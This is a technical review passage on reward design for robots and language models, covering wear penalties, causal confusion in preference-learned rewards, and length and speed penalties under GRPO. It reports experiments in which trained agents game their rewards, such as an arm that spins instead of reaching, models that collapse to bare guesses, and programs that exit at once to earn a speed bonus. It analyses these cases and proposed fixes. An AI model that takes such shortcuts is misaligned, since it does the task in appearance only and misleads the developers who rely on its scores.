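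Kang and colleagues also report a rare comparison on real hardware. An ankle gear fractured on the second flip when the robot was trained without the load penalty, but nothing broke in eight attempts when it was trained with the penalty. The evidence is encouraging but thin. If every flip had a one in five chance of breaking the gear regardless of training, eight flips in a row would pass without a fracture about 17 per cent of the time. A gear can also accumulate damage from earlier tests, so the flip that breaks it may not have done most of the damage.

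*SafeFall* (2025), which trains humanoids to fall with less damage, sets its joint-force thresholds from the load capacity in the hardware specifications. A separate torque penalty keeps the motors within their electrical limits. Separating them lets a designer see which limit a policy is approaching, whereas a single effort penalty would combine the two.

### Remaining life as a target

Researchers in health-aware control put a component's predicted lifetime into the reward. Jha, Weber and colleagues (2020), in *A Reinforcement Learning Approach to Health Aware Control Strategy*, simulated a motor with a wearing shaft. They reduced Archard's equation to a single variable, so that wear grows in proportion to shaft speed regardless of load. At full voltage the shaft wore out after 3.4 seconds, and the agent's goal was to make it last for 9 seconds.

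At each step the simulation predicted how long the shaft would survive if the voltage stayed the same. The reward subtracted the squared difference between the predicted and planned remaining life, along with smaller penalties for current, speed and voltage. After about 1,500 practice runs the agent had learned to use up the shaft's life at about 9 seconds.

The formula penalises speed and contains no reward for useful work. In this small example, the agent's only reason to turn the motor is the term that penalises any departure from the planned lifetime, including a shaft that lasts too long. A robot's designer would need a separate task reward, and would probably want to penalise only a lifetime that is too short. The model would also assign more wear to a fast, unloaded joint than to a slow one under heavy load, although Archard's full equation could rank them the other way round.

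Related work helps robots cope with joints that have already weakened. Zhang, Wang and Zuo (2026), in *Joint-Health-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Robust Robot Control Under Actuator Degradation*, multiplied each simulated joint's commands by a health value between 0 and 1. A neural network estimated these values from the last ten steps, and the policy used the estimates to shift effort towards healthier joints. On flat ground, Cassie, a two-legged robot, had an average return of 52.1 with this method, compared with 14.9 with an ordinary policy. But the method doesn't model how use causes wear. On a real robot, shifting effort this way might wear out the healthy joints sooner, and nothing in training would discourage this.

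### Real damage, few controls

Reports from physical robots show which part failed and under what kind of motion, which weight sweeps in simulation cannot do. A simulated torque total would not have revealed that a soccer robot's weak point was its knee gears, or that a jumping robot's ankle linkage could concentrate the force of a landing. The reports also show that a robot can still perform well when trained with a narrowly targeted penalty.

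These reports are much weaker evidence about cause. For a proper control, a team would have to run the unprotected policy on real robots until enough of them broke, which few laboratories can afford. Overheating is easier to study because a motor that shuts down in time can cool and run again. That helps explain why Qian and colleagues could measure running time with and without their method, while the soccer paper says only "rarely".

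Timid gaits are hard to interpret for a similar reason. In a webinar for the robotics company Humanoid, Kyle Morgenstein of the University of Texas at Austin showed a parkour robot that took many small, hesitant steps, a habit he calls "Drunken Robot Syndrome". He blames the large penalty for falling and, above all, poor system identification, meaning that the simulation did not match the real robot closely enough, though an observer might suspect a heavy effort penalty. This is his expert judgement, and he did not present an experiment that separates the causes. The soccer project offers some support for the role of the falling penalty. When Haarnoja and colleagues trained agents without first teaching them separate skills, and penalised them for being on the ground, the agents learned to get up and then stood still.

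Published cases are also a selected sample, so they can't show how often wear penalties distort the task. Morgenstein calls reward tuning more of an art than a science and says he found his preferred set of rewards by trial and error. The soccer team also chose its weights through an extensive search. Papers normally report the weights that worked and omit the ones that made the robot freeze or fall. The ANYmal team did report that a high penalty made its robot stand still, but it gave no count of failed runs.

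Some of the missing controls would not risk any hardware. For example, a team could train several soccer policies with and without the knee penalty, then compare their goals scored, speed and peak knee loads in simulation. Bench tests on spare gears could show which of those loads cause a fracture.

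## When the reward is learned from preferences and effort is mistaken for success

Designers who can't write a good reward function can train one from human preferences. In preference-based reward learning, a person watches pairs of behaviours and picks the better one in each pair, and a neural network learns a reward function that agrees with those choices. The robot then trains on the learned reward. Nobody sets a weight on effort, so the comparisons determine whether the learned reward rises with effort, falls with it or doesn't depend on it.

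The usual link between rewards and choices is the Bradley–Terry formula. If two behaviours A and B have learned returns r(A) and r(B), the predicted probability that a person prefers A is

P(A preferred) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

Returns of 3 and 1 give a probability of 0.88, and equal returns give 0.5. Only the difference matters, so returns of 103 and 101 also give 0.88. Training adjusts the network to make the recorded choices as probable as possible.

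### Credit for whatever accompanies success

Imagine a robot arm whose joints move at an average speed of 2 when it reaches its target and 1 when it fails. People always prefer the success. Four different learned rewards explain their choices equally well:

| Learned reward | Successful reach | Failed reach | Predicted preference for success | Spinning at speed 30, no reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
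| 4 × success | 4 | 0 | 0.98 | 0 |
| 4 × speed | 8 | 4 | 0.98 | 120 |
| 2 × success + 2 × speed | 6 | 2 | 0.98 | 60 |
| 3.8 × success + 0.2 × speed | 4.2 | 0.2 | 0.98 | 6 |

Only the first reward scores spinning below success. In the last one, speed has about a twentieth of the weight of success, but an arm that spins fast enough still scores higher than one that completes the task. Researchers call this error causal confusion, meaning that the reward increases with a feature that accompanies success but doesn't cause people's preference.

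The slow successes and fast failures in real data are often not enough for training to separate success from speed, as Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026) proved in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*. They studied a simplified, linear version of direct preference optimisation, which uses the same formula to train a language model on comparisons, but without a separate reward function. Even if people's choices depend only on the features that matter, and the number of comparisons is unlimited, training generally also gives weight to features that accompany them.

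With one feature of each kind, let c be the preferred behaviour's advantage in the feature that matters and s its advantage in the accompanying one. The weight on the accompanying feature is then proportional to

average(c²) × average(s) − average(c × s) × average(c)

Suppose the preferred arm always moves 1 unit faster, and ends 1 unit closer to the target in half the pairs and 3 units closer in the rest. The formula gives 5 × 1 − 2 × 2 = 1, so speed gets positive weight. The matching formula for closeness gives 0, so speed gets all the weight. This happens because a comparison records which behaviour won but not by how much, and a steady difference fits such records better than a varying one. Adding more pairs of the same kind doesn't correct the error, because the averages stay the same. The error is common but not inevitable, since the two parts of the formula can cancel, for example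 if the extra speed is on average a fixed multiple of the extra closeness.

### An arm that spins instead of reaching

Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, tested the problem on three simulated tasks. In Reacher, a two-jointed arm has to bring its fingertip to a target. In Feeding, a robot brings a spoonful of food to a person's mouth, and in Itch Scratching it scratches a spot on a person's arm. Each task has a known true reward. For Reacher it is

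true reward = −(distance to target) − (torque 1)² − (torque 2)²

so effort at either joint costs the same.

The researchers used the true reward in place of human judges. They trained an expert policy on it, then replaced between 0% and 100% of the expert's actions with random ones to produce runs of very different quality. Comparing every possible pair of 324 runs gave 52,326 comparisons. They trained a small network to learn a reward from these comparisons, then trained a new policy on that reward for a million steps, with three seeds per task. The test set had 1,770 comparisons between 60 other runs.

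| Task | Test accuracy of the learned reward | Success after training on it | Success after training on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Itch Scratching | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

Poor policy training can't explain these failures. In Reacher, the policy trained on the learned reward had an average return of 45.0 under that reward, while the successful policy had only 3.4. Under the true reward, their average returns were −42.7 and −5.6, respectively. Increasing the number of comparisons from 780 to 7,140 raised the success rate only from 4 to 5.3 per cent.

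The Reacher arm folded up and spun. The learned reward had correctly ranked a folded arm below a successful reach in the test data, but it also gave slight credit for joint speed, because fast states in the training data had slightly higher true rewards. The arm spun fast enough for this credit to add up. The learned reward should also have penalised torque at both joints. According to Tien and colleagues, it did so at the joint responsible for the spinning but rewarded torque at the other joint at nearly every step.

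Itch Scratching went wrong in a similar way. The true reward penalizes large actions, but the learned one rewarded commands to the arm's last two joints, so the robot turned the end of its arm in circles near the itch. In Feeding, the spoon approached the mouth from the front in most runs, so the learned reward was higher when the signed distance between spoon and mouth was lower. That distance becomes negative behind the head, and the robot moved the spoon past the mouth and even behind the person's head.

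Reward learning worked better in HalfCheetah, a simulated runner with a simpler true reward that depends almost entirely on forward speed. The reward learned from the largest dataset correctly ranked the expert above the policy trained with that reward. The policy still ran badly, but its training was at fault rather than the learned reward.

### Why the test set missed the fault

The test runs came from the same randomised experts as the training runs, so the 96.6 per cent accuracy was evidence only about similar behaviour. Tien and colleagues used three other tools to find out what had gone wrong.

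Gradient saliency measures how much the learned reward changes when one input rises slightly and the others stay fixed. The researchers calculated it at each step of a run and compared it with the range over which each input varied. An input with a small gradient can still change the reward a lot if it varies widely. In the last row of the invented table, the gradient for speed is 0.2, but a speed of 30 contributes 6 points. In Reacher, the gradients for joint speed were small, but the speeds varied enormously.

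The evidence from torque gradients is less clear than the evidence about speed. The gradient of −(torque)² is −2 × torque, which is positive when torque is negative, so a positive gradient isn't always an error. The researchers did find mostly negative torque gradients in a reward trained without the irrelevant inputs, which supports their interpretation.

The second tool compares the learned reward with the true one directly. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, proposed a distance called EPIC. It first removes any potential-based terms, since these don't affect which policies are optimal, and then calculates the correlation ρ between the two rewards over a chosen set of transitions:

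distance = √((1 − ρ) / 2)

The distance is 0 for rewards that agree perfectly, 0.71 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for opposite ones. Tien and colleagues measured it for a smaller and a larger reward network, once on the data used to learn the reward and once on the states that the resulting policy visited. The correlations below follow from the formula.

| Reward network | Distance on the reward's training data | Distance on the policy's states |
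|---|---|---|
| Smaller | 0.233 (ρ = 0.89) | 0.598 (ρ = 0.28) |
| Larger | 0.210 (ρ = 0.91) | 0.707 (ρ = 0.00) |

The larger network matched the true reward better on familiar data but did not correlate with it where the policy went. Gleave and colleagues had proved that a small distance limits how much true return a policy can lose, but only if the transitions used to measure the distance cover those that the optimal policies make. A small distance on data without fast spinning therefore guarantees nothing about a policy that spins. *STARC* (2023) later proved that no distance built like EPIC is sound, meaning that a small distance does not guarantee a small loss relative to the range of possible returns. Calculating the distance exactly also requires every possible transition, which *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) describes as feasible only in small environments.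 Finally, a designer who needs to learn a reward from people has no true reward to compare it with.

The last tool works without the true reward. A classifier learns to distinguish the states and actions in the reward's training data from those of the new policy, and its outputs are used to estimate the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much the two distributions differ. A high value means the policy has reached states or actions where nobody has checked the reward, but the policy may still be good, because one that outperformed every recorded run would also reach new states.

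### Irrelevant inputs, noisy choices and hidden food

Tien and colleagues then removed inputs that the true reward ignores. In Reacher, these include joint angles and speeds, and removing them improved the policy almost in proportion to the number removed. In Feeding, removing such inputs made little difference, because the misused input was the distance between spoon and mouth, which a correct reward also needs.

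One simulated judge made noisy choices, picking from each pair at random with probabilities given by the Bradley–Terry formula. It mislabelled less than 3 per cent of pairs, but the policies got much worse even though test accuracy stayed high. Some learned rewards with 99.5 per cent validation accuracy produced worse policies than others with 98.5 per cent.

Hiding relevant information had the largest effect. In another Feeding comparison, the robot succeeded 97.3 per cent of the time with the fully informed reward, which did much better than in the main experiment. When the reward network couldn't observe the food, success fell to 4 per cent. The robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food. A policy that also couldn't observe the food, but trained on the true reward, succeeded 99 per cent of the time, so only the learned reward needed this information. Effort is easy to hide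 in the same way, because a reward network that receives only video of a robot has no direct measurement of its motor torques, however much the judges care about them.

More data, a larger network, perfect choices and the removal of distractors all failed on Itch Scratching. Performance rose sharply only when the researchers added an input indicating whether the robot had just scratched successfully.

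### Attempts to correct learned rewards

Tien and colleagues tried to keep the policy near the data on which the reward is accurate by penalizing it according to a classifier's estimate of how far it had strayed. They tested four penalty strengths from 0.01 to 10. The results got worse, apparently because the agent could exploit the classifier's errors as well as the reward's. The researchers had trained the classifier beforehand and never updated it. A related penalty did work in Laidlaw and colleagues' diabetes simulation, so the failure may be specific to this version.

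They also collected new comparisons during training. In each of 50 rounds, they took ten runs from the latest policy, compared them with one another and with the original runs, and trained the reward and policy further. Test error remained low and success remained poor, even though the new comparisons should have exposed spinning as bad behaviour. They describe the experiment as preliminary.

Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024), in *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, studied which recorded runs a person should compare. In three of their six grid-world tasks, the agent carries a glass of water to a goal. The water ripples while the agent moves and settles when it stops. If most recorded runs end with the agent stopping at the goal, calm water accompanies success, and the learned reward may be high wherever the agent stands still.

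Their method, IMPEC, keeps a list of runs sorted from best to worst. It next picks the run whose rank would most reduce uncertainty about the reward, uses a few questions to place it in the list, and infers how it compares with every other run. In a task where the agent also has to avoid lava, the average return was 17.7 with IMPEC and 8.7 with ordinary preference learning. Most of the gap came from differences in how many of the five seeds learned the wrong goal. Chen and colleagues say the statistical evidence is not particularly strong. All the methods did badly on a task where the agent had to find a door.

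Clever selection can't help if the recorded runs never separate the two features. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, demonstrated this with answers from language models. Their true reward was a quarter truthfulness and three quarters instruction-following, and they varied the correlation between the two in the training data. As it rose from 0 to 0.9, accuracy on similar pairs barely moved, from 69.3 to 67.6 per cent, but accuracy on pairs where the correlation was negative fell from 64.5 to 57.8 per cent. Both features mattered, so the learned reward's error was in how it divided credit between them. A reward that has to weigh speed against effort faces the same difficulty. The researchers recommend collecting comparisons that deliberately vary the features.

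Another option is to ask people for the reasons behind their preferences. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) tests this on a simulated robot arm that has to pick up the larger of two cubes, which was always red in training. An ordinary learned reward was 98 per cent accurate with the training colours and 54 per cent accurate once the colours were swapped. Their method converts a reason, such as "the cube is larger", into a direction in the network's internal representation, and trains the reward to account for the preference using only that direction.

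When the network learned picking and placing together, with opposite colours in the two tasks, accuracy on swapped picking pairs was 60 per cent without reasons and 82 per cent with them. With ten times as many comparisons, accuracy rose from 57 to 69 per cent without reasons and from 73 to 91 per cent with them. A program supplied both the preferences and the reasons, so the experiment doesn't show how well people's own explanations would work. In a separate set of tasks, accuracy on an unfamiliar task correlated at 0.92 with the success of the resulting policies. That makes such pairs a much better test than ordinary held-out ones, provided the tester knows which patterns in the data to break.

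*Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning* (2025) and *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) instead change the reward model to make it less sensitive to features such as response length.

Moya and colleagues change the data. They add ties, pairs that are equally good but differ in accompanying features, and label the winner at random. If the learned returns of a tied pair differ by m, the average loss is

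−½ [log P(first preferred) + log P(second preferred)]

This loss is 0.69 when m is 0 and 1.13 when m is 2, so training pushes the difference towards zero, which it can do only by reducing the credit for the accompanying features. *Tie training can make DPO/RLHF-trained AIs generalize better* reports that, with correlations reversed, a neural network stayed near 25 per cent accuracy whether it trained on 2,000 ordinary pairs or 128,000, but reached about 70 per cent when ties made up a quarter of a large dataset. A small language model that recommended hotels improved from 64 to 87 per cent.

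The choice of ties also matters. In *Selective Tie Learning*, Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026) chose the ties on which the existing model most strongly preferred one of the two equal answers. With 500 ties, accuracy on a similar hotel task was 92.1 per cent, compared with 74.6 per cent for ties chosen at random. In a test with irrelevant emojis, accuracy was 68.4 per cent with the selected ties and 59.3 per cent with random ones.

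The researchers leave open how to find pairs that really are equal. This is especially difficult when effort matters, because two equally accurate reaches aren't equally good if one strains the motors more. Labelling them as a tie would train the reward not to penalize the strain. To remove credit for joint speed without removing the penalty on torque, a designer would need pairs that match in both accuracy and torque and differ only in speed.

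## Length and cost penalties in language-model training

For a language model, effort means tokens (the word fragments it writes one at a time), running time, and calls to tools such as a search engine. A reward based only on correct answers does not reflect any of these. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* that a correct answer earns the same reward at 50 tokens as at 2,000. *Spurious Tool Use* (2026) likewise notes that needless tool calls are not penalized if the final answer is right. Because longer answers cost more and take longer to produce, many developers add a reward for short answers, fast programs or few tool calls.

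A length penalty sometimes supports the main goal. *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* (2026) describes a model rewarded for its reasoning steps as well as its answers. Its answers grew until they became unstable, but adding a length penalty kept their length steady. However, a model that ends its answer early also avoids the penalty for everything it would have written, much as a robot that falls early avoids later penalties.

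### How GRPO scores an answer

Most of this work uses group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The model writes a group of answers to the same prompt, often 8 or 16, and the reward function scores each one. The algorithm then calculates

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. In the standard version, every token in an answer gets the same advantage. The group mean replaces the value function that PPO has to train.

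Suppose two of eight answers are correct and earn 1, while the rest earn 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct answer has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.58. If all eight earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group.

### Why the easier reward wins

In *Multi-Reward Hacking*, Li and colleagues analyse a single prompt with two rewards, each worth 0 or 1. The primary reward is for a correct answer and the auxiliary one might be for a short answer. The model can respond in three ways:

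| Response | Chance of being correct | Chance of being short |
|---|---|---|
| Give up | 0 | 0 |
| Shortcut | η | 1 |
| Honest attempt | η + (1 − η)ρ | η |

η is the chance that one answer satisfies both rewards, and ρ is the chance that an honest attempt is correct when it doesn't. With η = 0.1 and ρ = 0.9, an honest attempt is correct 91 per cent of the time and short 10 per cent of the time, so its average total reward is 1.01. The shortcut is wrong 90 per cent of the time but has a higher average total reward of 1.10.

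The main theorem covers every rule for combining the two rewards that is symmetric (swapping the rewards doesn't change the result), gives more for one success than for none, and never gives less for two successes than for one. If η and ρ are both below 1, GRPO's average update drives the probability of the shortcut to 1 from any starting policy, even one that nearly always makes an honest attempt.

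The proof compares the shortcut and the honest attempt under the same random draws. With probability η, both responses earn both rewards. Otherwise, the shortcut earns one reward, while the honest attempt earns one with probability ρ and otherwise nothing. The shortcut therefore never does worse, and it does better with probability (1 − η)(1 − ρ). Because an answer's advantage never falls when its own reward rises, the shortcut has the higher average advantage throughout training. Giving up has the lowest average advantage, and its probability approaches zero. The shortcut then displaces the honest attempt, and its probability approaches one.

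Shortcuts can take over slowly. In one calculation, the policy began with 45 per cent honest attempts and 5 per cent shortcuts. Honest attempts increased at first, and shortcuts took 10,235 updates to reach 99 per cent. A developer who checked only the early updates would have seen correctness improve.

The theorem's result also holds for exact policy gradient, which follows the true slope of the expected reward, so it doesn't depend on a quirk of GRPO. Under a symmetric rule, the shortcut already has the highest expected reward. Whether the outcome counts as hacking depends on the goal. For example, if correctness is worth 0.9 and brevity 0.1, the shortcut is the worse response whenever ρ is above 1/9.

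### Bare guesses and programs that exit at once

Li and colleagues tested this on Qwen3-4B, an open model with about four billion parameters. They trained it on hard mathematics problems for 500 steps, with a brevity reward for answers under 200 tokens. The table gives results on 1,498 other problems. Pass@4 is the chance that at least one of four answers is correct.

| Training reward | Pass@4 | Average length (tokens) | Answers both correct and short |
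|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 0.076 | 497 | 0.3% |
| Correctness only | 0.634 | 310 | 11.8% |
| Correctness and brevity, equal weights | 0.220 | 9 | 20.7% |
| Correctness 0.9, brevity 0.1 | 0.213 | 9 | 20.0% |
| Brevity paid only on correct answers | 0.581 | 175 | 33.2% |

With equal weights, the model stopped reasoning and guessed. When asked for the remainder when 46^925 is divided by 21, a smaller model trained this way wrote only a boxed "1", but the correct answer is 4. The larger model was right 20.7 per cent of the time with one guess and 22.0 per cent with four, so it mostly repeated the same guess.

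Two comparisons in the table could mislead a developer. The guessing model beat the starting model, but the starting model averaged 497 tokens under a limit of 512, so the limit probably cut off most of its answers. The guessing model also gave more answers that were both correct and short than the model trained on correctness alone, so a developer who tracked only that figure would have recorded an improvement.

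The program-writing experiments went the same way. A program was correct if it passed every test. In one experiment it earned the speed reward by running in under 60 milliseconds, which some correct programs can do. In the other the limit was 3 milliseconds, which no correct program met. The results for Qwen3-4B on 185 held-out problems were:

| Training reward | Pass@4, 60 ms limit | Average running time, 60 ms limit | Pass@4, 3 ms limit | Programs exiting within 3 ms, 3 ms limit |
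|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 0.593 | 486 ms | 0.593 | 25.5% |
| Correctness and speed, equal weights | 0.350 | 63 ms | 0.108 | 91.4% |
| Speed paid only on correct programs | 0.595 | 434 ms | 0.585 | 27.7% |

The smaller Qwen3-1.7B, trained with equal weights and the 3-millisecond limit, solved none of the problems.

### Why a smaller weight may not help

The natural response is to make brevity worth less. GRPO can cancel the change. Suppose all eight answers to a hard problem are wrong and one of them is short. If brevity pays 1, the mean reward is 0.125, the standard deviation is 0.331, and the short answer's advantage is

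(1 − 0.125) / 0.331 = 2.65

If brevity pays 0.1, the mean and the standard deviation are also ten times smaller:

(0.1 − 0.0125) / 0.0331 = 2.65

The short wrong answer gets exactly the same encouragement. Without a brevity reward, this group would have had no effect at all.

The brevity weight matters once a group contains a correct answer. Suppose that in a group of eight, one answer is correct and long, another is wrong and short, and the other six receive no reward. With equal weights, the first two each have an advantage of +1.73. With a brevity weight of 0.1, the correct answer has +2.63 and the short wrong one −0.11. Small weights therefore fail mainly on problems the model rarely solves. At the start of training, Qwen3-4B answered about 5 per cent of the held-out problems correctly. If every problem had been equally hard, two thirds of its groups of eight would have contained no correct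 answer, and uneven difficulty makes the share higher.

Li and colleagues also calculated which weights are safe in the two-reward model when no answer can earn both rewards. Under exact policy gradient, honest attempts win if the ratio of the auxiliary weight to the primary weight is below ρ. Under GRPO, when ρ was 0.2 or less, the shortcut won from both starting points they tried, even when the auxiliary weight was a thousandth of the primary weight. In another experiment, they rewarded negative final answers, which were correct for about 5 per cent of problems. A weight of 0.1 on this reward did no harm to Qwen3-4B, which had a pass@4 of 0.616, but it ruined Qwen3-1.7B, whose pass@4 was 0.040.

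Lowering the weight on brevity later in training may not undo its effects. One method lowered this weight automatically whenever more than half the answers were short. The weight fell to zero within about twenty steps, leaving correctness as the only reward, but the model still ended with nine-token answers and a pass@4 of 0.222. When a model repeats one guess, all eight answers that GRPO compares get the same score, which may be why the model couldn't recover.

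The cancellation also affects easy problems. When every answer in a group is correct, any difference in reward comes from the penalty. *TAR* (2026), which trains models to search less, proves that lowering the penalty's weight does not proportionally reduce its effect in such groups. If half the answers use a search, those answers have an advantage of −1 whether the penalty per search is 0.1 or 0.01. The result holds only while the spread in penalties is much larger than the small constant that implementations add to the denominator.

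This probably explains why a very small length penalty had a large effect in *Learning When to Stop* (Ning, Kuo and Gomes, 2025). The model in that paper reasons by passing internal states forward instead of writing words. The penalty had a weight of 0.0001 and applied only when every answer in the group was correct. When some answers were wrong, longer reasoning earned extra reward. One version of the model used 53 per cent fewer reasoning tokens, while its accuracy went from 49.7 to 50.1 per cent. Another used 62 per cent fewer and lost 3.3 points of accuracy. The researchers centred the penalty on zero to stop the model from trading accuracy for brevity. Centring has no effect in all-correct groups, because GRPO already subtracts the mean.

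One remedy is to change the denominator. *TRiMS* (2026) divides by the standard deviation of the whole batch so that a rare success in one group doesn't produce an outsized update. This would also reduce the effect of a small brevity weight in a group where every answer is wrong. Dr.GRPO, a variant of GRPO, skips the division. It still collapsed in Li and colleagues' equal-weight test, with a pass@4 of 0.212, because the shortcut yields more reward under equal weights however the algorithm scales the advantages.

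### Standardising each reward separately

Another family of methods standardises each reward before adding them up, to preserve information that a single total loses. *BalCapRL* (2026) proves that ordinary GRPO gives answers with the same total reward the same advantage, however different their mix of rewards. A correct long answer and a wrong short one with equal totals are therefore treated alike. *CorrGRPO* (2026) adds that a reward measured on a large scale can dominate the shared denominator.

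MO-GRPO, an early method of this kind, standardises each reward separately and then adds them up. This doesn't help in the all-wrong group, because correctness contributes nothing there and the short answer still has an advantage of 2.65 from brevity. In Li and colleagues' experiment, MO-GRPO reached a pass@4 of 0.217, no better than the plain sum, but they weighted the rewards equally. A weight of 0.1 applied after standardisation would cut the 2.65 to about 0.26, so separate standardisation could at least make small weights effective again.

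*GDPO* (2026) standardises each reward within the group and then rescales the totals across the batch. It reports better results than GRPO on both correctness and format in a tool-calling task. In *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, Verma (2026) tested four versions of a similar method, also abbreviated GDPO, on an agent that answers questions by searching, and none beat a single combined reward. Verma's explanation is that the agent's rewards for accuracy, use of evidence and low cost were correlated, so their separate signals partly cancelled. The trials were few and uneven, and one of the four ran out of memory after about 213 steps.

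### Paying for brevity only when the answer is right

Li and colleagues' own solution is gating, which pays the auxiliary reward only when the main task has succeeded:

reward = correct × (1 + λ × short) / (1 + λ)

The variables "correct" and "short" are each 0 or 1. With λ = 1, a wrong answer earns 0 whatever its length, a long correct answer earns 0.5, and a short correct answer earns 1. Groups in which every answer is wrong then have no effect on the language model. In the two-reward model, training with this rule leads to honest attempts from any starting policy, for any positive λ, as long as those attempts sometimes succeed.

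Rewarding only answers that are both correct and short gave a pass@4 of 0.219. A long correct answer then receives no more reward than a wrong one, so a model that can't yet solve problems briefly gets no reward for solving them at length.

Gating still lowered Qwen3-4B's accuracy on a single try, from 50.3 per cent with correctness alone to 43.8 per cent. The smaller Qwen model's accuracy stayed between 25.4 and 28.2 per cent as λ varied from 0.25 to 4, compared with 31.0 per cent for correctness alone. With λ = 1, 39 per cent of its answers were short and wrong. A model that learns to be brief on problems it can solve may also be brief on problems that need more work. On Llama-3.1-8B, with a limit of 128 tokens, gating reached 62.7 per cent and correctness alone 76.6 per cent. The plain sum did not collapse there, because the model learned to reason within the limit.

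A gate needs one reward to serve as the condition, or anchor. Li and colleagues propose choosing it by experiment. They trained a copy of the starting model on each reward alone for 300 steps and measured how far each copy had drifted, using KL divergence per token. The anchor was the reward that caused the least drift, which was correctness in every setting. For Qwen3-4B, the drift in mathematics was 4.18 for brevity and 1.01 for correctness; in programming, it was 0.69 for speed and 0.040 for correctness.

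The direction of the KL measurement affects the result. The researchers sampled text from the trained copy and measured how unlikely it was under the starting model, which exposes a new trick. Text sampled from the starting model would almost never contain the trick, and a test based on that text would have selected brevity over correctness for Qwen3-4B in mathematics.

The method assumes that the starting model rarely produces the shortcut. In the simplified model, once training on one reward has fully taken over, the drift is −log of the starting probability of the response that reward favours. If a model already gives bare guesses half the time and makes honest attempts 5 per cent of the time, the drift is 0.7 for brevity and 3.0 for correctness, so the test picks brevity as the primary reward. Li and colleagues acknowledge that low drift does not guarantee agreement with the true goal.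 Their method also requires an extra training run for each reward and allows for only one primary reward. Most developers already know which reward represents the main task and can simply gate on it.

### Penalties on the length of wrong answers

Lee and colleagues compared 11 reward designs on Qwen3-1.7B under identical training conditions. All eight methods that applied a continuous length term to wrong answers collapsed, as did one of the six that applied it only to correct answers or used a fixed threshold. A plain length penalty looked good at first. After 400 steps, answers were 41 per cent shorter and accuracy on a standard mathematics test was 86.8 per cent, compared with 88.8 per cent for the starting model. By step 1,200, accuracy had fallen to 68.0 per cent and answers averaged 561 tokens.

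They then fixed a brevity bonus for correct answers and varied the length term on wrong ones. At a weight of just 0.01, accuracy ended at 65.8 per cent, which they attribute to the cancellation in all-wrong groups. If half of 16 wrong answers have 1,000 tokens and half have 2,000, a penalty of 0.01 × length / 8,192 separates their rewards by about 0.001, and GRPO converts this gap into advantages of +1 and −1. Lee and colleagues describe the advantages as diverging to infinity when lengths become similar, but in a group of 16 they can't exceed √15, or about 3.9. The damage comes from giving trivial differences in length as much weight as the difference between right and wrong.

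The sensitivity test is weaker evidence than the overall count. With no length term on wrong answers, one run stayed at 84.4 per cent, but another fell to 59.6 per cent, much like the penalised runs. If every run had an even chance of collapsing, all three penalised runs would collapse one time in eight. The printed reward formula for these three runs also subtracts more from short wrong answers than from long ones, which is the opposite of what the explanation assumes.

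Lee and colleagues also argue that threshold penalties are immune, since they don't change with small differences in length. Li and colleagues' experiments provide a counterexample. Their brevity reward went to any answer under a fixed length, right or wrong, and it led to nine-token guesses. This can happen because GRPO only requires some answers in a group to score higher than others.

Lee and colleagues' own method, ACOER, gives a brevity bonus only to correct answers. It compares each answer's length with a moving average for recent correct answers. It raises the bonus by 2 per cent while accuracy holds and cuts it by 5 per cent when accuracy drops. The model kept its accuracy at 88.4 per cent while using 62 per cent fewer tokens than at the start, but on the hardest fifth of difficulty levels, accuracy fell from 78.4 to 74.6 per cent.

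### Comparing length only among correct answers

Peng, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Think Dense, Not Long*, found a problem even when only correct answers pay for length. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 − γ × length and a wrong one earns 0. If a fraction p of the group is correct, a correct answer's advantage before GRPO's division is

(1 − p) − γ × (length − p × average length of correct answers)

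If two of eight answers are correct and both are 4,000 tokens long, the formula compares them with a length of 1,000 tokens. With γ = 0.0001, each one's advantage falls from 0.75 to 0.45, although they are equally long. Dividing by the standard deviation brings both advantages back to +1.73, the same as without the penalty, so the reduction matters most for methods that skip this division.

Their method, DDCA, calculates separate advantages for correctness and length. It compares length only among correct answers and multiplies the result by p, so the penalty fades on hard problems. They argue that a fixed penalty suppresses necessary reasoning on hard problems and is too weak on easy ones. However, their results suggest that an ordinary penalty reduces accuracy more on easy problems. On GSM8K, a set of school-level problems, it cut one model's answers from 1,700 tokens to 224 and its accuracy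 from 86.9 to 77.2 per cent. On AIME25, a set of hard competition problems, accuracy fell by 3.6 points. GRPO inflates small differences within groups where every answer is correct, which would explain the larger loss on easy problems.

*Towards Flash Thinking via Decoupled Advantage Policy Optimization* (Tan, Gao and colleagues, 2025) corrects the sign of the advantage directly. A long correct answer can get a negative advantage, and a wrong answer can get a positive one if others in its group exceeded the length limit and scored −1. The paper's method, DEPO, keeps every correct answer's advantage positive and every wrong answer's at or below zero. It also gives less credit to tokens generated after the model first reaches the right answer.

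Papers often compare a model trained with a length or cost penalty to the same model before training. A fairer comparison is to a model given the same training but rewarded only for correctness, because that training usually improves accuracy and often shortens answers too.

| Method and starting model | Correctness only | With the length method | Reduction in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| DEPO, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 71.3%, 7,263 tokens | 71.1%, 4,656 tokens | 36% |
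| DEPO, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 57.2%, 7,864 tokens | 56.1%, 5,510 tokens | 30% |
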